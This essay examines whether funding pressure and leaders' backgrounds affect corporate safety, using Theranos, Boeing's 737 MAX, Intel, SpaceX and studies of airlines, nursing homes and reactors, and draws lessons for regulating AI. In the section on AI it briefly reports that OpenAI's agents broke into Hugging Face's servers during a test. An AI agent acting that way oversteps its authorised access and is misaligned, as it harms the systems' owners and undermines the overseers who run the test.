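A biotech company can spend ten years and hundreds of millions of dollars before it has anything to sell. Much of that money pays for tests that the law requires. In the United States, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a new drug on people. It usually starts with a few dozen volunteers, to look for serious side effects. It then gives the drug to a few hundred patients, to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. The last trials involve hundreds or thousands of patients, who are normally assigned at random to the drug or a comparison treatment. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market.

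The FDA's own scientists then examine the results, often down to individual patients' records, and decide whether the company may sell the drug. The people who judge the drug's safety are therefore different from the investors who funded it. A persuasive founder can get a weak drug into trials, but having raised $1 billion won't help the company win approval if the drug harms patients.

The need for FDA approval also changes what investors want. Because the FDA will eventually review the data, investors would rather find out early that a drug is dangerous, so biotech investors often pay in stages, as trial results come in. This may partly explain why the healthcare specialists in Gompers and colleagues' survey cared more about industry experience and less about passion than other venture capitalists did.

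The US drug approval system doesn't depend on companies having careful leaders. In 1960 an American company eager to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, applied for approval. For more than a year, Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress strengthened the law to make companies prove that a drug is effective as well as safe.

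Regulators still miss some dangers when they approve drugs. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Trials before approval are often too short or too small to detect such harm. The FDA also has a resource dependence, since fees from drug companies pay for much of its review work. A company owes the fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, which limits the influence the fee can buy.

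### Regeneron, Genentech and Theranos

Leonard Schleifer, a neurologist, founded Regeneron in 1988 and soon recruited George Yancopoulos, a molecular biologist, to lead its research. The company went public in 1991 without a product. Its drugs for a fatal nerve disease and for obesity failed in trials. Regeneron got its first drug approved in 2008 and had its first big seller three years later, with Schleifer still in charge. Shares with ten votes each helped protect the founders, who still had to persuade investors and larger drug companies to fund two decades of losses. Their success is good evidence that scientists can raise a lot of money, at least when investors can follow the science through trial results.

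Regeneron's record is weaker evidence that scientists can do without supervision. In March 2024 the FDA declined to approve one of its cancer drugs because the company hadn't made enough progress on the trials meant to confirm the drug's benefits. In 2020 the Justice Department sued Regeneron, alleging that it used a charity to pay kickbacks that increased sales of its eye drug. The company denied the allegation.

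Genentech became one of the most productive research companies in its industry even though a dealmaker ran it from the start. Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, approached the biochemist Herbert Boyer in 1976 about making a business out of genetic engineering. Swanson ran the company and raised the money, while Boyer kept his university post and gave the company scientific credibility. In 1978 its scientists and their collaborators made human insulin in bacteria, and Eli Lilly, a much larger drug company, won approval for it in 1982.

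Genentech also had trouble with the FDA. In 1987 the agency's advisers refused to recommend its drug for dissolving blood clots, which investors had expected to be a great success, and the share price fell sharply. The FDA approved the drug later that year, after Genentech supplied more data. Dividing the work between a dealmaker and a scientist didn't stop the company from breaking the rules. In 1999 it pleaded guilty to having promoted a growth hormone for uses the FDA hadn't approved, and some of that promotion took place while Swanson was in charge.

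Theranos best fits the fear about fundraisers. Elizabeth Holmes left university at 19 to start the company in 2003, and said its small analyser could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. Fortune (2018) reports that she raised more than $700 million through what the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) called an "elaborate, years-long fraud". The company was using competitors' machines for at least some of its tests. Advisory Board (2018) reports the SEC's allegation that Theranos told investors to expect $100 million of revenue in 2014, partly from military use in Afghanistan. The Department of Defense never deployed the analyser there, and Theranos took in a little over $100,000 that year.

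A gap in the rules let Theranos sell tests to patients without the review that a new drug gets. The FDA normally reviews diagnostic devices before a company sells them to other laboratories. But for decades it generally chose not to enforce its requirements for tests designed and used by a single laboratory, most of which came from hospitals. A different agency checked those laboratories' staffing and quality control but didn't approve most of their tests in advance. Theranos kept its analysers in its own laboratories and had customers' blood sent there.

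According to the SEC's complaint, as reported by RAPS (2018), Holmes told investors from late 2013 to 2015 that the company's tests belonged to this category and so did not need FDA approval. Advisory Board reports that the FDA had told Theranos in 2013 and 2014 that its analyser did need approval. The FDA had recognised the problem, but patients were already getting test results. Inspectors and journalists first examined the company closely in 2015, and it soon collapsed. Theranos later voided or corrected tens of thousands of test results.

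Holmes also had little to fear from her board, because she held a large majority of the votes. According to the SEC, she settled its case in 2018 by giving up that control, paying $500,000 and accepting a ten-year ban from running a public company. She and Theranos neither admitted nor denied the allegations. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors, but not on the charges about patients.

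Many of Elizabeth Holmes's largest backers were rich families with no special knowledge of diagnostics, while several specialist health investors turned her down. This suggests that fundraising skill was most dangerous where neither the regulator nor the investors insisted on data. Three famous companies can't show how often scientists or dealmakers behave well, and Theranos is famous because it was so extreme. But Theranos sold its tests for several years on the strength of a pitch, which Genentech and Regeneron could not have done with their drugs.

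The gap remained after the company closed. In 2024 the FDA adopted a rule to phase in its normal review of laboratories' own tests, but a federal court struck the rule down in March 2025.

### Intel and TSMC

A badly designed chip may be slow, late or unreliable, but it seldom endangers the public, and most countries don't require safety approval for it. Intel's history therefore offers some evidence about whether the need for capital pushes technical experts out of the top job, but almost no direct evidence about safety judgement.

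Scientists and engineers ran Intel for its first 37 years. The physicist Robert Noyce and the chemist Gordon Moore founded it in 1968, and the chemical engineer Andrew Grove and the materials scientist Craig Barrett followed them. Paul Otellini, who took over in 2005, had studied economics and business and spent much of his career in sales and management. Under Otellini, Intel earned record profits but turned down the chance to make the first iPhone's processor, because he didn't think the price would cover the cost. He later said his instinct had been to accept.

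Intel lost its lead in manufacturing under an engineer. Brian Krzanich, who had risen through its factories, was chief executive from 2013 to 2018, when Intel's next manufacturing process fell about three years behind schedule. He resigned over a relationship with an employee. After a seven-month search, the board chose Bob Swan, the finance chief and interim chief executive. In July 2020 Swan announced that the successor to the delayed process was about a year behind the company's target. Swan inherited most of the trouble, so Intel's problems began before a finance executive took over, though he may have been worse at fixing them than an engineer would have been.

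In 2021 Intel's board brought back Pat Gelsinger, who had helped design the company's processors in the 1980s. He began an expensive factory-building programme to catch up with competitors, and Intel needed capital more than it had for decades. It took money from private investment firms and the US government, lost almost $19 billion in 2024 and pushed Gelsinger out that December. His successor, Lip-Bu Tan, had founded a venture capital firm. Within about six months of Tan's appointment in March 2025, the US government had agreed to take a stake of roughly 10 percent, and SoftBank and Nvidia had agreed to invest billions more.

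This sequence supports the second premise better than anything in Intel's earlier history, because the company ran short of money and chose someone who was good at getting it. But the board was able to find a dealmaker who also had technical knowledge. Tan had studied physics and nuclear engineering and had run Cadence, which makes chip-design software, for more than a decade.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which overtook Intel, has always had engineers in charge. Morris Chang founded it in 1987 after a long career at Texas Instruments. Taiwan's government supplied about half of the initial capital and the Dutch company Philips more than a quarter. Chang handed over to Rick Tsai, another engineer, in 2005, but returned during the recession of 2009, reversed Tsai's layoffs and more than doubled capital spending the next year. That spending left TSMC well placed when smartphone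 sales grew rapidly. C. C. Wei, a later successor, has a doctorate in electrical engineering.

TSMC's success is consistent with the idea that technical leaders make better bets with large sums, but the company also benefited from making chips for other companies without competing with them. This helped it win orders from Apple, Nvidia and others, and each order gave it more practice. Tsai and Krzanich were also engineers, but TSMC's board replaced Tsai, and Intel's board lost patience with the results from its factories under Krzanich.

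Technical skill also doesn't guarantee candour about a flaw. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes gave wrong answers in division, which Intel already knew. Under Grove, a widely admired engineer, the company argued that ordinary users would almost never notice and offered replacements only to those who could show they needed one. IBM stopped shipping computers with the chip, customers were furious, and within weeks Intel agreed to replace any faulty Pentium on request, at a cost of $475 million. Grove's estimate of the risk to ordinary users may have been about right, but it took pressure from a large customer to make him accept that Intel shouldn't decide alone who got a replacement.

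### Boeing after the merger

Boeing bought its rival McDonnell Douglas in August 1997. According to a popular account, McDonnell Douglas's executives then took control of the combined company and put finance above engineering, which led to the crashes of two new 737 MAX airliners. The first crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

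People worried about Boeing's culture long before the crashes, so the claim about it isn't only hindsight. The Seattle Times' *Mcdonnell Douglas* (1997) predicted a culture shock as Boeing absorbed 64,000 employees, many of whom had spent their careers in military contracting. A later Fortune article, published while Philip Condit was still chief executive, described critics who thought Boeing had become more interested in profits than products, and noted that several McDonnell Douglas executives held surprisingly powerful positions. One of them, Harry Stonecipher, became chief executive in December 2003. The Los Angeles Times' *Some Hail, Some Fear Return of Boeing Ex-Exec* quoted a consultant who feared Stonecipher cared too much about immediate profit and recalled that McDonnell Douglas had declined while mostly building new versions of old planes.

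Stonecipher said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes him prominently. Many current and former employees told the committee's staff that production schedules and costs had gradually taken priority over technical and safety considerations. Peter Robison, a journalist who spent hundreds of hours interviewing Boeing engineers, also traced the change to leaders from McDonnell Douglas in From Day One's *Lessons of Boeing’s Cultural Decline*.

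The change in culture can help explain the crashes only if it affected particular decisions about the 737 MAX. The first was the decision to build it. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that would use up to 15 percent less fuel. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that the right answer was probably a completely new plane. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By August Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new plane.

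Finance mattered to Boeing's decision to update an old airliner, but so did competition. A new plane would have arrived years after the A320neo, and Boeing could have lost its most important market in the meantime. The decision was commercial, but engineers could have carried it out safely. Airbus had already chosen to update an old airliner, and its plane has a better safety record.

The 737 sits low, so its larger new engines had to go further forward and higher on the wings. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to rise, which can cause a plane to stall. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down automatically. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the plane to the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS kept pushing the nose down as the pilots tried to pull it up, more than 20 times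 on the Indonesian flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

Boeing's documents contain several warnings that might have prevented this. One engineer questioned the reliance on a single sensor in 2015, and others raised the effects of false readings and repeated activation in 2016. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. Boeing didn't tell the regulator about the test, which it had no legal duty to disclose. It also removed mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual.

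Money and scheduling explain some of these choices well. One of the programme's main goals was to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for 737 pilots, because that made the plane easier to sell. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, who talked airlines out of such training, wrote to a colleague that he saved the company "a sick amount" of money. Other mistakes look more like ordinary engineering failures. Boeing's engineers made MCAS more powerful partway through development and didn't redo their analysis of what would happen if it failed. Companies make that kind of mistake more often when they're in a hurry, but it can happen without time pressure.

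Boeing's safety problems also started before the merger. Two older 737s crashed in 1991 and 1994, killing 157 people. Boeing defended the design for years, but investigators eventually concluded that a jammed valve had probably turned the rudder the wrong way.

### Engineers, lawyers and accountants at the top

The professional backgrounds of Boeing's chief executives don't fit the popular account very well.

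| Chief executive | Background | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Allen, 1945–69 | Lawyer | Boeing moved into jet airliners and built the 747 |
| Philip Condit, 1996–2003 | Engineer | Bought McDonnell Douglas |
| Harry Stonecipher, 2003–05 | Physics degree, General Electric, McDonnell Douglas | Tried to run Boeing more like a business |
| Jim McNerney, 2005–15 | Business degree, General Electric, 3M | Chose to update the 737 |
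| Dennis Muilenburg, 2015–19 | Engineer | The 737 MAX got its certificate, and both crashes followed |
| David Calhoun, 2020–24 | Accounting degree, General Electric | The 737 MAX returned to service, and a panel blew off one in flight |
| Kelly Ortberg, from 2024 | Engineer | Took over after the panel accident |

FlightGlobal ranked Allen, a career lawyer, first among Boeing's leaders up to 2015. An engineer led Boeing when it bought McDonnell Douglas, and another led it when it removed MCAS from the manual and kept the 737 MAX flying after the first crash. Fortune (2024) offers a better explanation than job titles. It faults Stonecipher, McNerney and Calhoun, who had all worked at General Electric, for being detached from the factories, and argues that aerospace experience helps only if a chief executive is a hands-on operator. Calhoun already knew the industry well from running General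 Electric's aircraft engine business.

Boeing wasn't short of capital in these years. Between 2013 and 2019 it paid shareholders $17.4 billion in dividends and spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks, according to research by the economist William Lazonick that the House committee cites. That is about six times the estimated cost of developing a new airliner. Most of this spending came after Boeing chose to update the 737, so it can't explain that choice, but Boeing could easily have afforded more testing. Its leaders were under pressure to please investors but didn't need their money, so the case is better explained by adaptation to what shareholders reward than by resource dependence.

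The Boeing case also shows that self-interest can do little to protect a company from disaster. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost twice the cost of developing the new plane it had decided not to build. A lender or shareholder who foresaw the crashes would have insisted on the second sensor, but none seems to have known there was a problem to ask about.

### What the regulator missed

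An airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA had the power to stop the 737 MAX, and it spent five years examining the plane. Several official reviews investigated why the FAA didn't find the fault.

The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, partly because it can't employ enough specialists in every technology. Boeing employees could therefore approve parts of the plane for the government, whereas drug companies run their own trials but the FDA's staff make the final judgement from the data. The FAA divided its examination of the 737 MAX into 93 plans and at first delegated 35 of them. It kept responsibility for examining the flight control system, including MCAS, for several years before delegating that too.

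The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) is the most favourable review. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process and that the process was effective. Because the 737 MAX was an update, the FAA had concentrated on what was new and what the changes affected. The experts the committee interviewed all said that certifying it as a new plane would not have made it safer. The committee also warned against dismantling delegation, which it thought had helped make American aviation extremely safe. But it described its work as collaborative and said it wasn't an official investigation. Senator Maria Cantwell complained that the report defended a system "in clear need of improvement", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao*.

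The House committee's Democratic staff wrote a much harsher report after an 18-month investigation. They blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that had become too close to the company. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts after Boeing objected.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is probably the best guide to the technical dispute. The FAA set up the review, but the team also included experts from NASA and nine foreign regulators. The team concluded that delegation doesn't make flying less safe if the regulator stays properly involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. Boeing changed the software during certification without updating all the documents, and nobody evaluated it as a complete system. The FAA office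 that supervised Boeing may also have had too few specialists.

None of these reviews found that Boeing had simply skipped the certification process. The Special Committee took compliance as a sign that the system worked, whereas the House staff thought that two crashes of a compliant plane proved the rules inadequate. The international team's view was closer to that of the House staff. It wrote that as systems become more complex, no set of rules will cover every situation, so a plane can satisfy all the rules and still be unsafe.

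Delegating FAA work to Boeing employees created a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did this work, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about consequences if they reported it. One employee in this role raised concerns about MCAS inside Boeing that year but didn't pass them on to the FAA. Boeing had people with good safety judgement, but the concerns didn't reach anyone outside the company who could act on them.

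The Indonesian investigators spread the blame more widely, listing nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). They criticised the design and certification of MCAS, and also faulted the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a Florida company that supplied the sensor (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). The day before the crash, a different crew had survived the same failure because an extra pilot worked out how to switch the system off, but the captain didn't record this in the maintenance log. Better maintenance or a fuller log entry might have saved Flight 610, but the second crash happened at a different airline with a good reputation for training.

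The merger is therefore one plausible cause among several. It probably made Boeing more sensitive to cost and less willing to listen to its engineers. Competition from Airbus created the hurry, and delegation and a poorly informed regulator let the mistake through. There is no unmerged Boeing to compare against, so the size of each contribution is guesswork. The culture seems to have lasted. In 2024 a panel of outside experts still found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its workers on safety, as well as fear of retaliation among employees who check the planes (Koenig 2024, for AP). The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

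### SpaceX and its founder

Elon Musk has both raised the money and directed the engineering at SpaceX. He founded the company in 2002 with about $100 million of his own. He is its chief executive and chief engineer, and he controls most of the votes. SpaceX's first three launches failed. The fourth reached orbit in September 2008, when the company was nearly out of money. Three months later, SpaceX won a $1.6 billion NASA contract to carry cargo to the International Space Station.

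NASA later gave SpaceX and Boeing the same assignment, which allows an unusually direct comparison. SpaceX, whose founder understood both the financing and the engineering, did better with less money. In 2014 NASA agreed to pay Boeing up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion to carry astronauts to the space station. SpaceX did so in 2020. Boeing followed in 2024, but its capsule developed helium leaks and thruster failures on the way, and NASA decided to bring the two astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule.

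Musk might not have been as careful on his own. NASA reviewed the design, followed the tests and had to certify the capsule before its astronauts flew in it regularly. When a SpaceX capsule exploded in a ground test in 2019, with nobody on board, the company had to find the cause and satisfy NASA that it had fixed it. SpaceX has taken more chances where no such customer was involved. In December 2020 it launched a prototype of its Starship rocket without meeting the FAA's conditions on the danger an explosion could pose to the public. In 2024 the agency proposed fines of about $633,000 for violations at two other launches, and Musk threatened to sue it for overreach.

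Musk's companies also allow a rough comparison between industries. SpaceX built one of the most reliable rockets in history, while xAI got one of the lowest grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. This suggests that a leader's conduct depends heavily on who else has to agree, but rockets and chatbots differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove much. For example, a rocket failure usually happens in public, within minutes, and costs the company money, so even a reckless owner has to care about reliability.

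### What carries over to AI

Drug approval offers the most useful lesson for AI. If someone outside the company judges the product, society doesn't have to make investors choose careful leaders. A gifted fundraiser with average safety judgement can run a drug company fairly safely, because a regulator decides what goes on sale. American law doesn't currently require frontier developers to get approval before releasing a model, though some proposals would license developers or models. For now, developers largely design their own tests and decide for themselves whether those tests are good enough.

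Drug trials would be much harder to copy for AI than the principle behind them. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and a trial can measure whether patients do better or worse. A general-purpose model has many uses, users keep discovering more, and its developer may replace it within months. A drug trial also limits the damage by exposing only a few people at first. That works for harms that happen to one patient at a time, but a model that helps somebody start an epidemic could do its worst damage the first time anyone uses it that way.

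Approval before sale might also come too late for AI. Drugs and airliners do nearly all of their harm after customers start using them, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. A regulator who looked only at finished products would have missed it. An outside judge would need some say over how developers train and test their models as well as what they release.

Aircraft certification is the closer model, including its weaknesses. Like the FAA, an AI regulator would depend on the company's own experts to explain a complicated system that keeps changing. Boeing's staff made MCAS more powerful during a five-year review, and the FAA didn't fully understand the new version. AI developers change their systems far more often. Outside evaluators with access like an employee's, which Anthropic has promised, could help, but only if the company has to tell them about every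 important change and they can report their findings without losing access.

Employees need similar protection. Whichever side is right about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, employees who see such a case may hesitate before talking to an outside evaluator. Some of Boeing's representatives hesitated in the same way before they reported pressure.

Aviation became very safe partly by investigating every serious crash and changing the rules afterwards. The AI industry can learn from small accidents in the same way, and the Hugging Face break-in led to an outside investigation. The approach fails for an accident so large that nobody can correct the mistake. Even in aviation it was slow. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the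 software, and a second one crashed three months after the estimate.

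## Do finance and leadership change safety records?

Unlike Boeing's history, studies of many companies can compare those that ran short of money, changed owners or hired a new kind of leader with similar companies that didn't, and count the accidents, recalls or deaths in each group. These studies are relevant to the fourth premise, that a leader's safety judgement affects how safely the company acts. But most of them are about money, and a shortage of money could make any leader less careful.

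### Airlines after a bad year

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She tested whether an airline had more accidents in the year after a fall in its operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of revenue. She used the previous year's margin because accidents are expensive and could themselves lower the margin in the year they happen. She also adjusted for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the general improvement in aviation.

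When an airline's margin was one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher, it had 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. At early-1980s accident rates, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures.

Bad managers might both lose money and neglect maintenance, which would produce this pattern even if money had no effect on safety. Rose therefore compared each airline with its own long-run average, and the relationship became stronger.

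The main weakness of this evidence is that accidents are rare. The average airline had 1.3 a year, and a fatal one about every six years. Rose's basic estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the comparison within airlines meets it. The effect seemed strongest at smaller airlines, with no clear effect at large ones. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to borrow, or that regulators may watch them more closely, giving them less opportunity to skimp on safety.

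By contrast, a later study by Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target, BYU News reports. An accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that results were above or below the target. Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target. If he is right, a listed AI developer that is about to narrowly miss its forecast may be under more dangerous pressure than one whose investors expected its large losses.

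### Debt and recalls

Debt can have a similar effect to low profits, because the borrower has to make payments even in a bad year. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Badly run companies may borrow more and also make worse products, so the study also used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries for reasons outside any one company's control.

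Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because companies have some control over whether they happen, and a hidden defect doesn't lead to a recall. If companies short of money are more likely to hide defects, the true effect of debt on safety is larger than the effect measured from recalls.

An AI developer's long compute contracts could have the same effect as debt.

### Nursing homes under private equity

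Private equity firms buy whole companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied what happened when such firms bought nursing homes. The data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes in the US between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms acquired 1,674. The study counted deaths among 4.2 million short-stay patients, either during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

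In a simple comparison, deaths at nursing homes rose by about 2 percent after a private equity buyout, relative to other homes. But the homes began taking healthier patients after they changed hands, which would hide some of the harm. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the fact that people tend to choose a home nearby. Some patients went to a private equity home mainly because it was closer, and how far they lived from one had no apparent connection with how ill they were. Among these patients, private equity ownership raised deaths by 11 percent.

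After a buyout, nursing homes' interest payments more than tripled, and nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses, whose work is more medical, and seemed to maintain quality for the sickest patients. The extra deaths were mostly among lower-risk patients.

The national study's weakness is that private equity firms choose which homes to buy. They preferred large homes in cities, so their ownership might have a different effect elsewhere. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio also used distance and found little decline in quality, but it didn't examine deaths. Evidence from hospitals is similar to the national result, with research cited by NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2026) finding 25 percent more complications under private equity ownership.

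### Owners who cared about profit and didn't reduce safety

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would spend less on safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared how safety changed at the reactors that utilities sold and at those they kept, and found that it improved after the sales.

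The reactors that changed hands had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. Other researchers had found that the same reactors produced much more electricity after the sale. In a summary of her work, Hausman (2014) suggested that both results had the same cause. A running reactor was extremely profitable at market prices, so each day of shutdown cost the new owners a lot of money. The old utilities could charge prices based on their costs and may have had less reason to avoid shutdowns.

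Her estimates are imprecise. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) re-analyzed this research, correcting what it described as errors in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. Without 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that the sales did no measurable harm is stronger than the evidence that they made reactors safer.

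Private equity also seems to have made many workplaces safer. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied more than 13,000 workplaces at 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007, and compared them with workplaces of similar size in the same industry. Annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11 to 15 percent, from the four years before a buyout to the four years after it.

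Government inspectors who arrived without warning also found fewer violations after buyouts. Their findings provide a check on the injury records, which employers keep themselves and which might have improved only because the new owners discouraged reporting. Executives told the researchers that their companies had begun to monitor operations more closely, including safety in some cases.

As with nursing homes, the buyers chose their targets, and companies that attract a buyer may have been about to improve anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) reported no such fall in injuries at companies that were already private. They linked the improvement at listed companies to relief from the stock market's focus on short-term results. If they are right, going public could make a company less willing to spend on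 safety that takes years to pay off.

### When profit supports safety

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Rose studied companies that were short of money, as did Kini and colleagues, whereas Hausman studied owners with a stronger reason to make money. A company can be keen on profit and still have plenty of cash. If a safety measure costs $10 million now and saves $5 million a year by preventing shutdowns, an owner who wants profit will pay for it, but one who may be bankrupt in a year might not.

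In the buyouts that Cohn and colleagues studied, injuries fell less when the buyer used more debt, which is consistent with this distinction. The researchers had debt figures for only some of the companies.

The nursing home results are harder to explain, because the same kind of owner reduced injuries in other industries. The difference may depend on whether poor safety costs the owner money and whether anyone outside the company can detect it.

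| Setting | What an ordinary failure costs the owner | Who can detect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors | Lost sales during a shutdown | Inspectors who can close the plant | No clear harm, possibly an improvement |
| Workplaces | Fines and disruption | The injured worker, and inspectors | Fewer injuries |
| Nursing homes | Often little | Families and inspectors, with difficulty | More deaths |

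The government provides about 75 percent of the average US nursing home's revenue. Patients usually go to the closest home, and research has found that information about quality had little or no effect on their choices. When a frail patient dies, relatives may have no way of knowing that more staff would have prevented it. An owner can therefore cut care without losing much income.

The three industries differ in too many ways for the table to prove this explanation, but comparisons within the nursing home industry support it. Gupta and colleagues found that the homes most dependent on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, accounted for the decline in quality. They also cite a study in which private equity owners increased nurse staffing at homes that faced more competition and reduced it at homes that faced less.

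Hausman's explanation also depends on a strong regulator. A dangerous reactor costs its owner money partly because the government can order it to shut down. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) reports that new safety requirements for US reactors multiplied from about 1970 and that companies waited longer for licences. The new owners therefore bought reactors in an industry that had been closely regulated for decades. No American regulator has comparable power over frontier AI developers.

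An owner also has to expect future profits to have a financial reason to invest in safety. Hausman warned that a company running a plant close to permanent closure might skip repairs because it would have little future income to protect. An AI developer that expected to lose to its competitors could be in a similar position if its investors thought one more risky release was its only chance to stay competitive.

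### Do different leaders run companies differently?

Pfeffer and Salancik doubted that executives matter much. One way to test this is to follow managers from one company to another, as *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) did for about 500 top managers and 600 large US companies, using data from 1969 to 1999. If a manager borrowed heavily at one company and then at the next, the manager was probably the reason.

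After researchers accounted for differences between companies, knowing who the managers were explained, on average, more than four additional percentage points of the variation in company policies. Managers mattered most for acquisitions, dividends, cost-cutting and how comfortably profits covered interest payments. Managers with a business degree tended to be more aggressive.

This is evidence that leaders differ, but not that boards lose control of them. Bertrand and Schoar point out that a company that has already decided to expand may hire someone known for expanding. The expansion would then follow the manager's arrival without being the manager's idea. The study also measured financial decisions, and someone who makes bold acquisitions isn't necessarily careless about accidents.

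Leaders may matter more in frontier AI than in an average large company. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos built a mathematical model in which managers have limited attention and focus on what they know best. In a complex environment, small differences in expertise can lead companies to behave very differently. For example, a chief executive who best understands financing might ask about failures far less often than one who best understands how AI systems fail. The model doesn't measure how often this happens.

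### Doctors, managers and hospital deaths

Hospitals are better for studying effects on safety, because researchers can count deaths and some chief executives are doctors. In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, Goodall (2011) looked up who ran the top 100 US hospitals for cancer, digestive disorders and heart treatment in a 2009 ranking by *US News and World Report*. Hospitals with a doctor in charge scored 8 to 9 points higher on a 100-point quality scale, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

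Goodall compared hospitals at a single point in time, so the best hospitals may simply attract or prefer doctors as leaders. The quality score is also only partly a measure of safety, because it combines death rates and a small safety index with staffing, equipment and the hospital's reputation among doctors.

A newer study from Chile has a stronger design and supports choosing a different kind of leader. Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, studied a reform that made public hospitals recruit their chief executives competitively and pay them better. Deaths in the hospitals fell by 8 percent, and changes in the mix of patients didn't explain the drop. The new system replaced doctors who had no management training with people who had studied management.

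Hospitals adopted the reform at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had adopted it with those that hadn't yet. They collected the educational and professional backgrounds of every public hospital manager in Chile from 2005 to 2019, according to Columbia Business School. The improvement came from the hospitals that recruited better chief executives, which suggests that higher pay didn't just make existing executives work harder. But the reform changed recruitment and pay together, so we can't tell whether competitive recruitment would have attracted the same people at the old salaries.

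The results from Chile contradict Goodall's less directly than they seem to. The doctors who were replaced in Chile hadn't studied management, while Goodall's hospitals were among the most prestigious in America and could probably find doctors who were also good managers. Medical knowledge and management training may both help, but neither study tested the two separately at the same hospitals.

*The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* found little evidence that chief executives in England's National Health Service affected their hospitals' performance, including patient outcomes, although their pay varied as if they did. The results may differ from Chile's because Chile was replacing unusually weak leaders, while England was moving capable people between hospitals that no individual could change quickly. If so, leadership matters most when a selection system has been letting in people who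 can't do the job.

### Separating the leader from the pressure

A good test would change the leader while keeping the finances the same, and do the reverse. None of these studies does both. A buyout often changes the owner, the debt and the chief executive within a short time, so the nursing home results don't isolate the effect of any one change.

Rose's comparison within airlines comes closest to isolating the effect of financial pressure. It controls for lasting differences in competence but not for changes of leader, and airlines may well have replaced their chief executives after a bad year. In the buyouts of listed companies, injuries fell less at companies that replaced the chief executive, so changing the leader doesn't seem to explain the improvement. But new owners may have kept good chief executives and replaced those with the worst problems, so this isn't evidence that replacing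 a leader is bad for safety.

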